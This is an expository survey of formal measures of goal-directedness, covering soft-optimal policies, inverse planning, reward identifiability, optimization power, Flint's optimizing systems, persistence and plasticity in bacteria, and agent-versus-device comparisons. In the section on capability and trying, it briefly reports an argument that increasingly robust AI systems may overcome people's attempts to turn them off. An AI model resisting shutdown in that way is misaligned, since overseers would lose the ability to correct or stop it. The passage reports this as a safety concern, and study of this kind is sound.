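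−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + β(Σ *pᵢUᵢ* − 1.5) + μ(Σ *pᵢ* − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each *pᵢ* is zero:

−ln *pᵢ* − 1 + β*Uᵢ* + μ = 0

Each *pᵢ* is therefore e^(β*Uᵢ*) times a factor that is the same for every path. Since the probabilities add up to 1, that factor must be one divided by the sum of the exponentials:

*pᵢ* = e^(β*Uᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(β*Uⱼ*)

This is the soft-optimal policy. Each extra piece of cheese multiplies a path's probability by e^β. To get an average of 1.5 pieces, this factor has to be about 2.30, which makes β about 0.83.

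Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the highest-entropy forecast has the best worst-case expected score under logarithmic scoring. In our example, its expected score is −0.90 per trial whichever of the three policies the mouse follows. A forecaster who assumed the mouse followed the first policy could score higher, but would score minus infinity as soon as the mouse took the empty path.

The mouse with cheese on its left or right has a utility of +1 for going towards the cheese and −1 for going the other way, so the odds that it goes towards the cheese are e^(2β) to 1.

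| β | Odds | Probability of going towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.69 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |

MacDermott and colleagues give a β of ln 2, or about 0.69, for the mouse that chooses the cheese four times in five. β describes how strongly differences in utility affect the mouse's choice. When β is zero, they have no effect, and as β grows, the mouse's behaviour approaches optimality. When β is negative, the mouse tends to avoid whatever has the higher utility.

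β, often called a rationality parameter, depends on the scale of the utilities as well as on competence. Doubling all the utilities and halving β gives the same policy. From these choices alone, we can't tell whether a mouse badly wants cheese but is careless, or is careful but hardly interested.

When an agent makes several moves, the utility of each action includes the value of the situations it leads to, calculated by working backwards from the last move. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on a simulated mechanic repairing a car that would not start. The mechanic might care about the customer's costs, the time taken or its own profit. Their model estimated how much weight the mechanic gave to each, then predicted its next action better than a model that only counted how often each action had occurred, even with about a tenth of the training data.

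Dennett claimed this kind of advantage for the intentional stance. However, Ziebart and colleagues had programmed the mechanic to pursue a weighted combination of these aims, with random noise, so a model based on goals was likely to fit its behaviour. They don't cite Dennett, and they took the mathematics from Jaynes and information theory.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, investigated whether people infer goals by a similar calculation. They cite both Dennett and Ng and Russell, and present their model as a precise version of the intentional and teleological stances. It assumes that an agent plans soft-optimally, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

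P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be heading for A or B, and makes a move that has a probability of 0.8 if its goal is A and 0.2 if its goal is B. The probability that its goal is A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. After a second move with the same probabilities, it rises to 0.94.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move around a grid of 17 by 9 squares containing a wall and three possible goals. The experimenters told them each dot was an intelligent alien. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien make up to four complete journeys and predicted its route from a new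 starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared four models. In M1, the alien has a single fixed goal. In M2, the goal can change along the way, and in M3, the alien can visit a subgoal first. H is a heuristic that uses only the latest move and predicts that the alien is heading for whatever it just moved towards. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is perfect.

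| Experiment | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best planning model. They differed most clearly on animations in which the wall had a gap. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap, so going around the wall was evidence that it wanted A. When its latest moves fitted both goals equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. M2 reproduced this judgement, but H did not take the earlier detour into account and rated the two about equally.

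The third experiment provides stronger evidence that people infer goals from whole paths. An alien that makes one small detour may have wandered off course. If it passes through the same square from several starting points, especially when this takes it far out of its way, it probably means to go there. People's predictions followed this pattern, and only M3 matched them well. M1 always predicted the direct route. In M2, each detour meant the alien had changed its mind, so the model predicted more changes in future.

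No single model best matched people's judgements in all three experiments, which raises the worry that some kind of goal can always be found to fit. Baker and colleagues replied that people may choose the kind of goal as well as the goal itself. They calculated how probable the aliens' paths were under each model, without using anyone's judgements. In each experiment, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgements.

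These results concern how people attribute goals. The experimenters had drawn the paths, so the aliens had no real goals to check the answers against. They had also told participants to treat the dots as agents. Baker and colleagues suggested modelling how people decide whether something is an agent by comparing intentional explanations of its movement with explanations suited to inanimate objects.

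Their model is also closer to the infants' teleological stance than to Dennett's. It assumes that the alien can see everything relevant, so the alien's beliefs always match the facts and the model doesn't have to represent them separately. Later psychologists nevertheless treated this work as one tradition. Liu and Spelke (2016), for example, credit Dennett, Gergely and Csibra, and Baker and colleagues for the idea that we expect agents to seek rewards with the least effort.

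### Separating goals from irrationality

All these methods assume that we know roughly how an agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what we could infer without that assumption. They described an agent as a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence, biases and mistakes.

Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese. Each row of the table describes a reward function and a planner that together produce exactly this behaviour.

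| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It takes the best action |
| To avoid cheese | It takes the worst action |
| Nothing | It goes towards cheese, whatever it wants |
| To make each move that it in fact makes | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Moving the cheese would not help us choose between them, because every row predicts that the mouse will follow it. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so no further observation could help. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy, as in the third row.

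Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The last two rows require little more than that description, so they are already about as short as an explanation can be.

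Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't rule out the second row either. To turn the first explanation into the second, we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner reverse it again, which adds very little to the program. For example, the soft-optimal policy depends only on β multiplied by the utility, so it stays the same if we change the sign of both. A mouse that likes cheese and has a β of 0.69 behaves exactly like one that dislikes cheese and has a β of −0.69.

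Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the explanation we would accept for a human is more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify the strength of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. The simplicity results also depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language that describes the preferred explanation in a single symbol. They hold for languages that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few steps.

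To infer a goal, we therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that we can't learn from behaviour alone. Assuming that the agent is soft-optimal with a positive β excludes the cheese-hating mouse. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we can recover a soft-optimal agent's reward function up to a constant if we observe the agent in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. A discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

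But people do not make mistakes purely at random. If someone repeatedly puts off a task because of a bias towards the present, we may wrongly infer from a soft-optimal model that they don't want to do it. Researchers can add particular biases to the planner, or start with a soft-optimal planner and adjust it to fit the data. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) derive conditions that determine which errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour the standard models can tolerate.

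Armstrong and Mindermann do not cite Dennett, but their result explains why his procedure must begin by deciding to treat a system as rational. Dennett defended this starting point by appealing to natural selection. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related proposal, which treats apparent irrationality as a good use of limited computation in our ancestors' environments. They object that this would work only if human goals were roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they are not.

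All four rows of the table give the same prediction of what the mouse will do, so someone can predict its behaviour without knowing which row is right. Someone who wants to help the mouse needs to know, because they have to decide whether to give it more cheese or take the cheese away.

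## 2008 to 2026: Scoring systems by the outcomes they reach despite disturbance

An observer who already knows what a mouse wants can measure how well the mouse gets it, or how much interference the mouse can overcome on the way, without inferring its goal from its movements. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a score for the first, and in 2020 Alex Flint based a definition of optimization on the second.

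### Optimization power

The score in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) requires a ranking of the possible outcomes, from most to least preferred, and a way of counting them. We count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and compare that with the number of all outcomes:

optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

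Suppose the cheese is in one corner of an 8-by-8 grid, and the mouse prefers to end up as few moves from the cheese as possible. The table shows the score for several places where the mouse might stop.

| Moves left to the cheese | Squares at least as good | Share of the grid | Optimization power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6% | 6.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.7% | 4.42 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.4% | 3.42 |
| 7 | 36 | 56% | 0.83 |
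| 14 | 64 | 100% | 0 |

Each extra bit means the mouse has hit a target half as large. Yudkowsky used logarithms because many achievements are so improbable that the raw fractions would be too small to work with. A one-in-a-trillion outcome scores only about 40 bits, and you could shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times without producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The score uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't reflect how much better one is than another. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Setting it to the right position takes one bit of optimization, the same as turning a tossed coin to heads.

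A high score can also come from luck. A mouse dropped on a random square of the grid would score 1.24 bits on average, and one in 64 such mice would land on the cheese and score the full 6 bits.

The score also depends on the size of the space. A mouse that reaches the cheese on a 16-by-16 grid scores 8 bits instead of 6, although the larger grid may be no harder for a mouse that can smell the cheese from anywhere. One reader of the post complained that the score depended more on problem size than on anything else, and didn't account for how many attempts the system had made. Yudkowsky had left out effort on purpose, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another. He also expected that we could almost never calculate the score exactly for real problems, and offered it as an ideal to compare rougher methods with.

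Another reader asked how optimization power differed from wealth, which also lets people bring about unlikely outcomes. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, and he replied that he did not equate it with bits of optimization in any one domain. The 2008 score does not by itself measure intelligence in this sense.

### When a goal is worth assuming

Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has about a one in a billion chance of occurring. After seeing the tosses, someone could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would give the mind 30 bits of optimization power. *Measuring Optimization Power* addresses this problem by testing whether the supposed preference makes the total description shorter. It doesn't in this case, because stating the preferred sequence takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses.

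A preference is worth assuming only if it saves more than it takes to state, as with the mouse's hundred choices between left and right. Yudkowsky called this making an "epistemic profit". Some of the evidence is needed to establish that there is an optimizer, and some to find out what it prefers and how powerful it is. The remaining evidence has to be worth more than the evidence already used.

Yudkowsky wrote that this test "tells us when to take the intentional stance". He did not name Dennett, but the term is Dennett's, and the test closely resembles the one in *Real Patterns*. Yudkowsky took the message-length idea from the minimum message length version of Occam's razor, in which the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest combined message for the hypothesis and the data. His formula scores an outcome, but his argument for supposing that there is an optimizer at all concerns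 prediction, so the post belongs partly to the family of behavioural-fit measures.

Yudkowsky added the condition that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. This excludes Dennett's lectern. Similarly, if a coin always comes up heads, we learn nothing more by saying that it wants to. Like Dennett, he conceded that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans as we predict machinery, so he accepted that the condition depends on what the observer knows.

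The number of bits can also mislead us about whether there is an optimizer. A reader compared the score to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed by chance alone. Suppose that every mouse that wants cheese walks all the way to it. A mouse that stops one square short scores 4.42 bits, and fewer than one randomly placed mouse in 20 would do as well. Yet stopping there is evidence that the mouse doesn't want cheese, because a mouse that did would have kept going. To weigh the evidence, we also need to know how probable the result would be if the mouse did want cheese, which a behavioural-fit measure takes into account.

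The formula in the post does not require anyone to disturb the system. Yudkowsky mentions disturbance only when discussing explanation. He thought it was better to explain a system as an optimizer than by its mechanism when we can disturb it enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but still predict a narrow final outcome. The stockbroker and the woman's husband in Dennett's examples fit this description.

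A clockwork mouse that always walks to the bottom right corner scores 6 bits if the cheese happens to be there, the same as a mouse that follows the smell of the cheese. To tell them apart, we could average the score over trials with the cheese in each of the four corners. The clockwork mouse would get 6 bits once, 0.83 twice and 0 once, for an average of 1.9, while the other mouse would still average 6. This difference depends on the choice of trials, which the definition of optimization power doesn't specify.

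### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires it to recover from disturbances anywhere within a broad basin of attraction. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's definition, which is based on how improbable the final state is and assumes that the optimizing mind can be separated from the world it acts on.

Flint's first example is a computer program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x*, and adjusts it to minimize (*x*² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves *x* slightly downhill. If a programmer overwrites *x* while the program is running, the program continues from the new value and usually reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

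The table shows both cases for a program that takes steps 50 times as large as those in Flint's version, so it needs fewer. In the second run, somebody changes the guess to 2 just after step 2.

| Step | Left alone | Overwritten after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.334, changed to 2.000 |
| 3 | 1.393 | 1.200 |
| 4 | 1.410 | 1.334 |
| 5 | 1.413 | 1.393 |
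| 6 | 1.414 | 1.410 |

This is negative feedback. When the program is close to the answer, each step removes about four fifths of the remaining error, so the program behaves like the machine that approached the lamp with a *k* of 0.8.

The program can also overshoot like that machine, so its basin is smaller than Flint suggested. He counted every number the computer can represent as a possible starting point, but with his step size, a guess above about 22.4 makes the program overshoot by more each time and never settle. A negative guess close to zero leads to −1.414, which we could add to the set of targets. A guess of exactly zero stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. The program is still robust over a wide range. We can easily work out its limits because we can read all of its code, but we rarely have such a complete description of an animal.

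In a larger example, a team of builders is sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If somebody knocks down a few walls, the builders rebuild them. Flint treats the whole chamber as the optimizing system, which tends to move towards states containing the finished house.

### A ball in a valley, with and without a robot

A barrier across the slope would stop a ball rolling down a valley. Flint added a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the new system recovers from many more kinds of disturbance and is a stronger case of optimization. There could be a series of systems between the two, each a little more robust than the last.

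The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect. It is hard to stop a ball rolling downhill with a microscopic change, but changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. Another small change might reverse a sign in its program, so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, about as robustly as before.

*The ground of optimization* uses these differences to describe optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, which is how many ways and how severely we can disturb a system before it stops tending towards its targets. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles its code.

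Duality is the extent to which we can separate the part of a system that does the optimizing from the part it works on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase. It is harder for a tree, according to Flint, since no single part directs the tree's growth. Even its DNA is hard to single out as the optimizer, because every cell has a copy and damage to a few copies makes little difference. The tree is still very robust, and may grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base.

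Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase to a different place. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, we would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once, and generally no microscopic change will make the ball roll somewhere else. Ashby had separated the choice of a target from the work of regulation, and retargetability indicates how separable the two are in a particular system.

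Flint gave no formula for any of these dimensions and did not combine them into a score. Counting the kinds of disturbance a system can survive involves the same choices as comparing a gun that copes with wind to one that copes with more aircraft positions. Experimenters can use his framework to decide what to vary, but they might still disagree about which of two systems is more robust.

### Bottle caps and livers

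Daniel Filan had challenged definitions like Yudkowsky's with the example of a bottle cap. A cap keeps water molecules in a bottle, although there are far more arrangements in which some of them are outside. If each of 100 molecules were equally likely to be inside or outside without the cap, the cap would score 100 bits for keeping them all in, yet it seems absurd to call it an optimizer.

Flint excluded the cap because it only keeps the water where it already is. If you put a molecule outside, the cap does nothing to bring it back, so the basin is no larger than the target set. This reasoning excludes ordinary caps, but a cap that let molecules in and never let them out would gradually collect all the water vapour in a sealed room, so it would qualify under his definition. A black hole pulling in the matter around it would also qualify. Flint accepted such cases and conceded that his definition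 did not yet define agency well.

Filan also asked whether the liver of a person trying to get rich is optimizing for money, since the person could not earn money without it. Flint thought the question had no answer. In his view, the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan disagreed. He thought a liver does optimize, since it reliably performs certain tasks in the body, but not for income.

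Filan's answer seems better where we can test the parts separately. When the body's chemistry changes, the liver responds in ways that help restore it, but it doesn't respond to a fall in the person's salary. We can therefore apply Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 test of changed circumstances to a part as well as to a whole, as long as we can say what counts as the part's surroundings.

### Where Flint's definition came from

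Flint's essay looks much like a continuation of the work of Ashby, Sommerhoff and Nagel, but it cites none of them and doesn't mention Wiener, Rosenblueth or Dennett. The only authors it discusses are the AI writers Yudkowsky, Filan, Eric Drexler, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Flint wrote that he drew strong inspiration from Garrabrant and Demski's work on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are physically part of the world they reason about. The only older theory he connected with his definition was dynamical systems theory.

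One reader commented that the essay recalled attempts in the 1950s, inspired by Wiener, to define purposeful behaviour as robust convergence on a goal state. The comment doesn't show that Flint had read the earlier work, so we can say only that his definition resembles the cybernetic ones.

*The ground of optimization* has had more influence on later writing about AI. Dozens of later posts link to it, the most recent from May 2026, though a link doesn't show that the writer adopted the essay's definition.

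### Attractors and learning

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy won a prize for her review of the essay in the *2020 Review*, a reassessment of LessWrong posts. She argued that the definition was not especially new because it describes what mathematicians call an attractor, as Flint had acknowledged. She also considered the phrase about perturbations redundant, since a system that reaches its target from every state in the basin will still reach it after a push that leaves it inside the basin.

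This is correct if the description of the state includes everything relevant. A barrier in the valley then counts as a different starting state, and the robot makes the basin larger because it can also reach the target from states with barriers. So the mathematics already covers disturbance, and the size and shape of the basin distinguish one system from another. The phrase still has some practical use as a reminder to experimenters to interfere with the system instead of only watching it.

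Kosoy's more serious objection was that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The review summarised this as "agency = optimization + learning". If we ignore learning, bacteria count as optimizing for infection and a warming climate counts as optimizing for higher temperatures. Pandemics, climate change and AI are very different dangers, and treating them all as risks from optimization would not help.

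Flint's framework can describe the result of learning as a larger basin. Suppose the starting state includes the layout of a maze. A mouse that can learn its way around will reach the cheese in mazes it has never seen, so its basin includes many more layouts than that of a mouse that knows only one route. But the framework wouldn't distinguish the mouse that learns from one born with the right response to every maze, and it doesn't specify how wide a basin must be for a system to count as an agent.

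Kosoy also preferred a utility function to a fixed set of targets, since an agent usually ranks outcomes as better or worse instead of dividing them into good and bad. Another reader gave a similar example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. A higher speed would always be better, so there is no target state. Flint saw the problem, but worried that some preference ordering will fit anything a system does. For example, we could say that a falling stone prefers each position to the last. Excluding such orderings would take another rule, such as a requirement that they be simple, and he thought adding one was risky. Yudkowsky's test of message length is a rule of this kind.

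A further objection concerns programs that find an answer in one step. A program could find the square root of two by solving the equation with algebra instead of making a series of guesses. It would find the same minimum as Flint's program, but there would be no intermediate guess for anyone to overwrite. The reader who raised this objection thought the algebraic method was clearly optimization. The case resembles the snake's strike, which is too quick for feedback but which Sommerhoff's definition could include.

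The size of the basin also depends on how we describe the system. A program that repeatedly sets an 8-bit variable to zero reduces 256 possible states to one, which scores 8 bits on Yudkowsky's scale. If the same variable is stored in 64 bits, the program scores 64 bits, although its task is no harder.

### Capability and trying

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked the definition and tried to use it to restate some common arguments about AI. He defined a task as an environment together with a set of target states. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for those targets. The robot solves the task of getting the ball past the barrier because the valley tends towards that result only when the robot is in it. An AI is more general if it can solve more tasks and a wider variety of them. Shah argued that as AIs become more robust, they may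 also overcome the disturbance of people trying to turn them off.

Some researchers want an AI that tries to do what its user wants, even if it sometimes fails. Shah could not restate this important idea in Flint's framework. He thought it requires a notion of "motivation", "goals" or "trying", which the framework deliberately leaves out, and he counted this as a disadvantage.

Shah's example is that he might be capable of locking puppies in cages, but he wouldn't do it. Someone who looked only at the outcomes of his behaviour would see no caged puppies, and could not tell whether he was unable or unwilling to cage them. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't book your train may have tried and failed because the website was broken, or it may not have been trying.

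Flint agreed that it was very difficult to say much about intentions from the outside. He suggested that an AI with the right intentions might be one that achieves the user's goal in a large range of favourable conditions, though perhaps not after unlikely mistakes or in unusual circumstances. The assistant that was trying would then succeed once somebody repaired the website. But it is hard to define favourable conditions except as those in which the system succeeds, and the same problem arises with the obstacles that might keep the cat from its mouse. Flint accepted that his suggestion missed the main point of the original idea, which was to look inside the AI and understand its goals.

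### Persistence and plasticity in bacteria and a person

The biologists Lee and McShea took persistence and plasticity from the philosophical debate and measured them in living things. Unlike Flint, they name their predecessors. They credit the two properties to Nagel and Sommerhoff in the first sentence of their paper, and later discuss Braithwaite and the 1943 paper. Their citations document a link between the older accounts of purpose and a modern measure of outcome robustness.

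They defined persistence as the tendency to move towards the goal more often than chance would predict. If *G* of a total of *N* moves bring the system closer to the goal, and a randomly moving system would get closer with probability *R*, then

persistence = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

A system that always moves closer to its goal has a persistence of 1, and one that moves at random has an expected persistence of 0. On an open line *R* is 0.5, so a mouse that moves toward the cheese four times in five has a persistence of 0.6. *R* can be different near an edge or on a grid. If only one of the four moves open to an animal brings it closer to the goal, *R* is 0.25.

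Unlike Nagel's, this definition does not mention disturbance. Lee and McShea reasoned that a disturbance only leaves the system in a new place, so they could measure its tendency to approach the goal from wherever it was. This lets them use ordinary recordings of undisturbed animals. But it assumes that an animal just pushed to a spot behaves like one that got there by itself, which may not be true if the push frightened or injured it.

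Their measure of plasticity compares distances. They plot the length of each path against the distance from the starting point to the goal, and fit a straight line. If the line has slope *S*,

plasticity = 1/*S*

A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel containing a chemical that attracts it. The concentration of the chemical rose steadily towards one end. *E. coli* swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction, and its straight runs are longer when it swims towards a higher concentration. The bacteria cannot digest this chemical, so the "goal" was a place that attracted them without feeding them.

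Lee and McShea divided the channel into 11 bands and noted every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. In one band near the middle, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up, or 52.3 per cent, which gives a persistence of 0.045. The bias is tiny, but it was in the same direction in nine neighbouring bands, where persistence ranged from 0.03 to 0.05. To measure plasticity, they drew an arbitrary finishing line across the channel and used only the bacteria that reached it. Plasticity was 0.71 for one line and 0.50 for another at a higher concentration.

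In the second experiment, a person moved one finger along a grid of 17 by 9 points to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person searched 40 times, starting from the centre each time, with the heat in different places. On average, the person began to feel the heat about 3.9 grid units away, where one unit was roughly 2.5 centimetres. When the finger was between three and four units from the source, 85 of 120 moves brought it closer. Random moves would have brought it closer 44 per cent of the time, so persistence was (0.708 − 0.442)/(1 − 0.442), or 0.48.

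| | *E. coli* | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.03 to 0.05 in most of the channel | 0.39 to 0.48 within 4 units of the heat, 0.09 to 0.26 between 4 and 12 units |
| Plasticity | 0.71 and 0.50 | 0.18 |

The person did better than chance even where there was no heat to feel. Lee and McShea explain that someone who can see the edge of the plate will turn back towards the unexplored part, which is usually where the heat is. The formula does not correct for this, so sensible searching counts as movement towards a goal the person has not yet found. Searching also makes the paths long and lowers plasticity. The grid lowers plasticity slightly too, because the finger could not move diagonally but Lee and McShea measured starting distances in a straight line.

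They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and can differ for the same system in different places. The person's persistence, for example, was clearly higher where the finger could feel the heat. They also conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, because the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse.

The second conclusion needs better evidence than this comparison. Lee and McShea themselves say that comparing the two species' scores is not meaningful, because the experiments were so different. The bacteria's measured plasticity may also be too high, because it leaves out bacteria that didn't reach the finishing line while the camera was recording. Those that started far away and wandered were the least likely to reach it, so long paths look rarer than they were.

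A thought experiment in the paper is more convincing. One person keeps a goal constantly in mind but approaches it in fine zigzags. This person is persistent, because nearly every move brings a little progress, but inefficient, because the path is very long. Another person drifts about in small random steps but occasionally remembers the goal and makes a long dash straight towards it, and so is efficient but seldom persistent. A single number would not show this difference, and Lee and McShea suggest there may be further components, such as how steady a system's persistence is over time.

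McShea had proposed from 2012 onwards that goal-directed systems share a structure in which something moves within a larger "field" that directs it. The gradient in the channel and the wall that guides your hand when you feel for a light switch in the dark are both such fields. On this view, much of what brings a system back on course lies outside it. The measures do not depend on this theory, but they reflect the same idea, because changing the field can change the score. In the paper's example, a blindfolded man who can smell a pizza from up to 10 metres away may have a great deal of persistence within that distance but has none beyond it.

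Neither measure excludes a ball in a bowl. In a bowl of thick syrup, a ball would sink directly to the bottom from wherever it was released, and would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, well above the bacteria and the person. Lee and McShea intend their scores for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and do not claim that the scores can show whether something is goal-directed. Users also have to know in advance where the goal is.

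## 2018 to 2026: Scoring systems by how well a goal predicts their behaviour

A ball sinking through syrup scores higher than both the bacteria and the person on Lee and McShea's measures, because these don't compare the goal with any other explanation. A behavioural-fit measure lets an observer check whether "it wants to reach the bottom" predicts the ball's behaviour better than a description that mentions no goal. The measures researchers have built since 2018 differ a good deal in which goal-free description they use for this comparison.

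### Agents and devices

Baker and colleagues had suggested comparing intentional explanations of a movement with explanations suited to inanimate objects. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) works out such a comparison for an artificial observer. It describes a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it optimises. These two descriptions correspond to Dennett's physical and intentional stances. The paper leaves out his design stance.

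A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a curve. Another of the paper's examples is a network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the board, picking moves without searching ahead. But describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, so it is shorter to say that it wants to win at Go.

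To get a probability, the observer starts with two collections of hypotheses, called mixtures. One contains many devices and the other contains many goals. Each hypothesis has a weight for how plausible it was beforehand, and each mixture predicts a path with the weighted average of its members' predictions:

M(path) = Σ weight of hypothesis × P(path | hypothesis)

If the observer considers the two mixtures equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

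P(agent | path) = M_agent(path) / (M_agent(path) + M_device(path))

For example, if the agent mixture gives a path a probability of 0.03 and the device mixture gives it 0.01, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.75.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved along paths they chose, around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, an agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually takes a best move towards it, but makes mistakes at some fixed rate. The mixture averages over all rates from 0 to 1. A device responds only to the kind of cell ahead and its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible moves, there are 24 combinations, and 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) ways to assign a move to each.

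The device mixture learns the triangle's habits from its past moves. In a new context, it gives each move a probability of 1/4. Each time the triangle goes up in that context, the probability of "up" rises, first to 2/5, then to 3/6, then to 4/7. A simple habit therefore becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions.

The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave to each path, so lower numbers are better.

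| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The straight path therefore favours the agent by about 940 to 1. Circling and wall-following strongly favour the device. (For wall-following, the probability that Orseau and colleagues report does not match these figures, but the device wins easily either way.)

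The triangle on the slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Yet its path favours the agent by about 98,000 to 1, far more than the straight path does, partly because a longer path gives more evidence. The probability therefore measures how confident we should be that the triangle has one of these goals, not how well it pursues the goal.

The random path gets a 92 per cent probability of being a device, but this figure only compares two mixtures that both describe the path poorly. An observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture.

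### The choice of hypotheses

The goal-changing triangle sets off towards one balloon and then goes to another. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.14 and the comparison overwhelmingly favours the device. Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, citing Baker and colleagues' finding that people often infer a change of goal. This lowered the score for the same path to 30.30, and the comparison favoured the agent.

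The choice of devices matters as much. Devices that respond only to the next cell and their last move cannot steer towards a distant balloon. Suppose we add a device that has a built-in list of the right move from every square and predicts the straight path exactly as well as the agent mixture does. If it gets half the weight in the device mixture, the odds in favour of the agent fall from about 940:1 to about 2:1.

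Such a list is long, so we could give it little weight. Orseau and colleagues consider a general rule that does this, which includes every device that a computer program can describe and gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*). These programs include a planner, which takes a goal and works out the best moves. A planner with a goal built in is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, so it counts as a device. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device by adding the planner's length, which is a fixed number of bits. The agent description's advantage can never exceed that number of bits, however long we watch.

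They also consider giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which would penalise planners. This might create the opposite problem, where almost everything looks like an agent, because the agent mixture's planning time is not penalised. They suggest compensating by giving complicated goals less weight, for example by doubling the penalty for a goal's length, though we could not determine by observing the triangle whether doubling is the right amount.

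This is a formal version of Nozick's objection to Dennett. Nozick's Martians find physical calculation easy, so they might give a complicated device as much weight as we give a simple one. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer. They call the probability subjective, and their paper is subtitled "a relative definition of agency".

### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the choice of devices by comparing a goal with chance. Their measure, MEG, tries every soft-optimal policy for a utility function, from β = −∞ to β = ∞, and keeps the one that best predicts the system:

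MEG = max over β of the expected value of Σ [ln *p*_β(move) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)]

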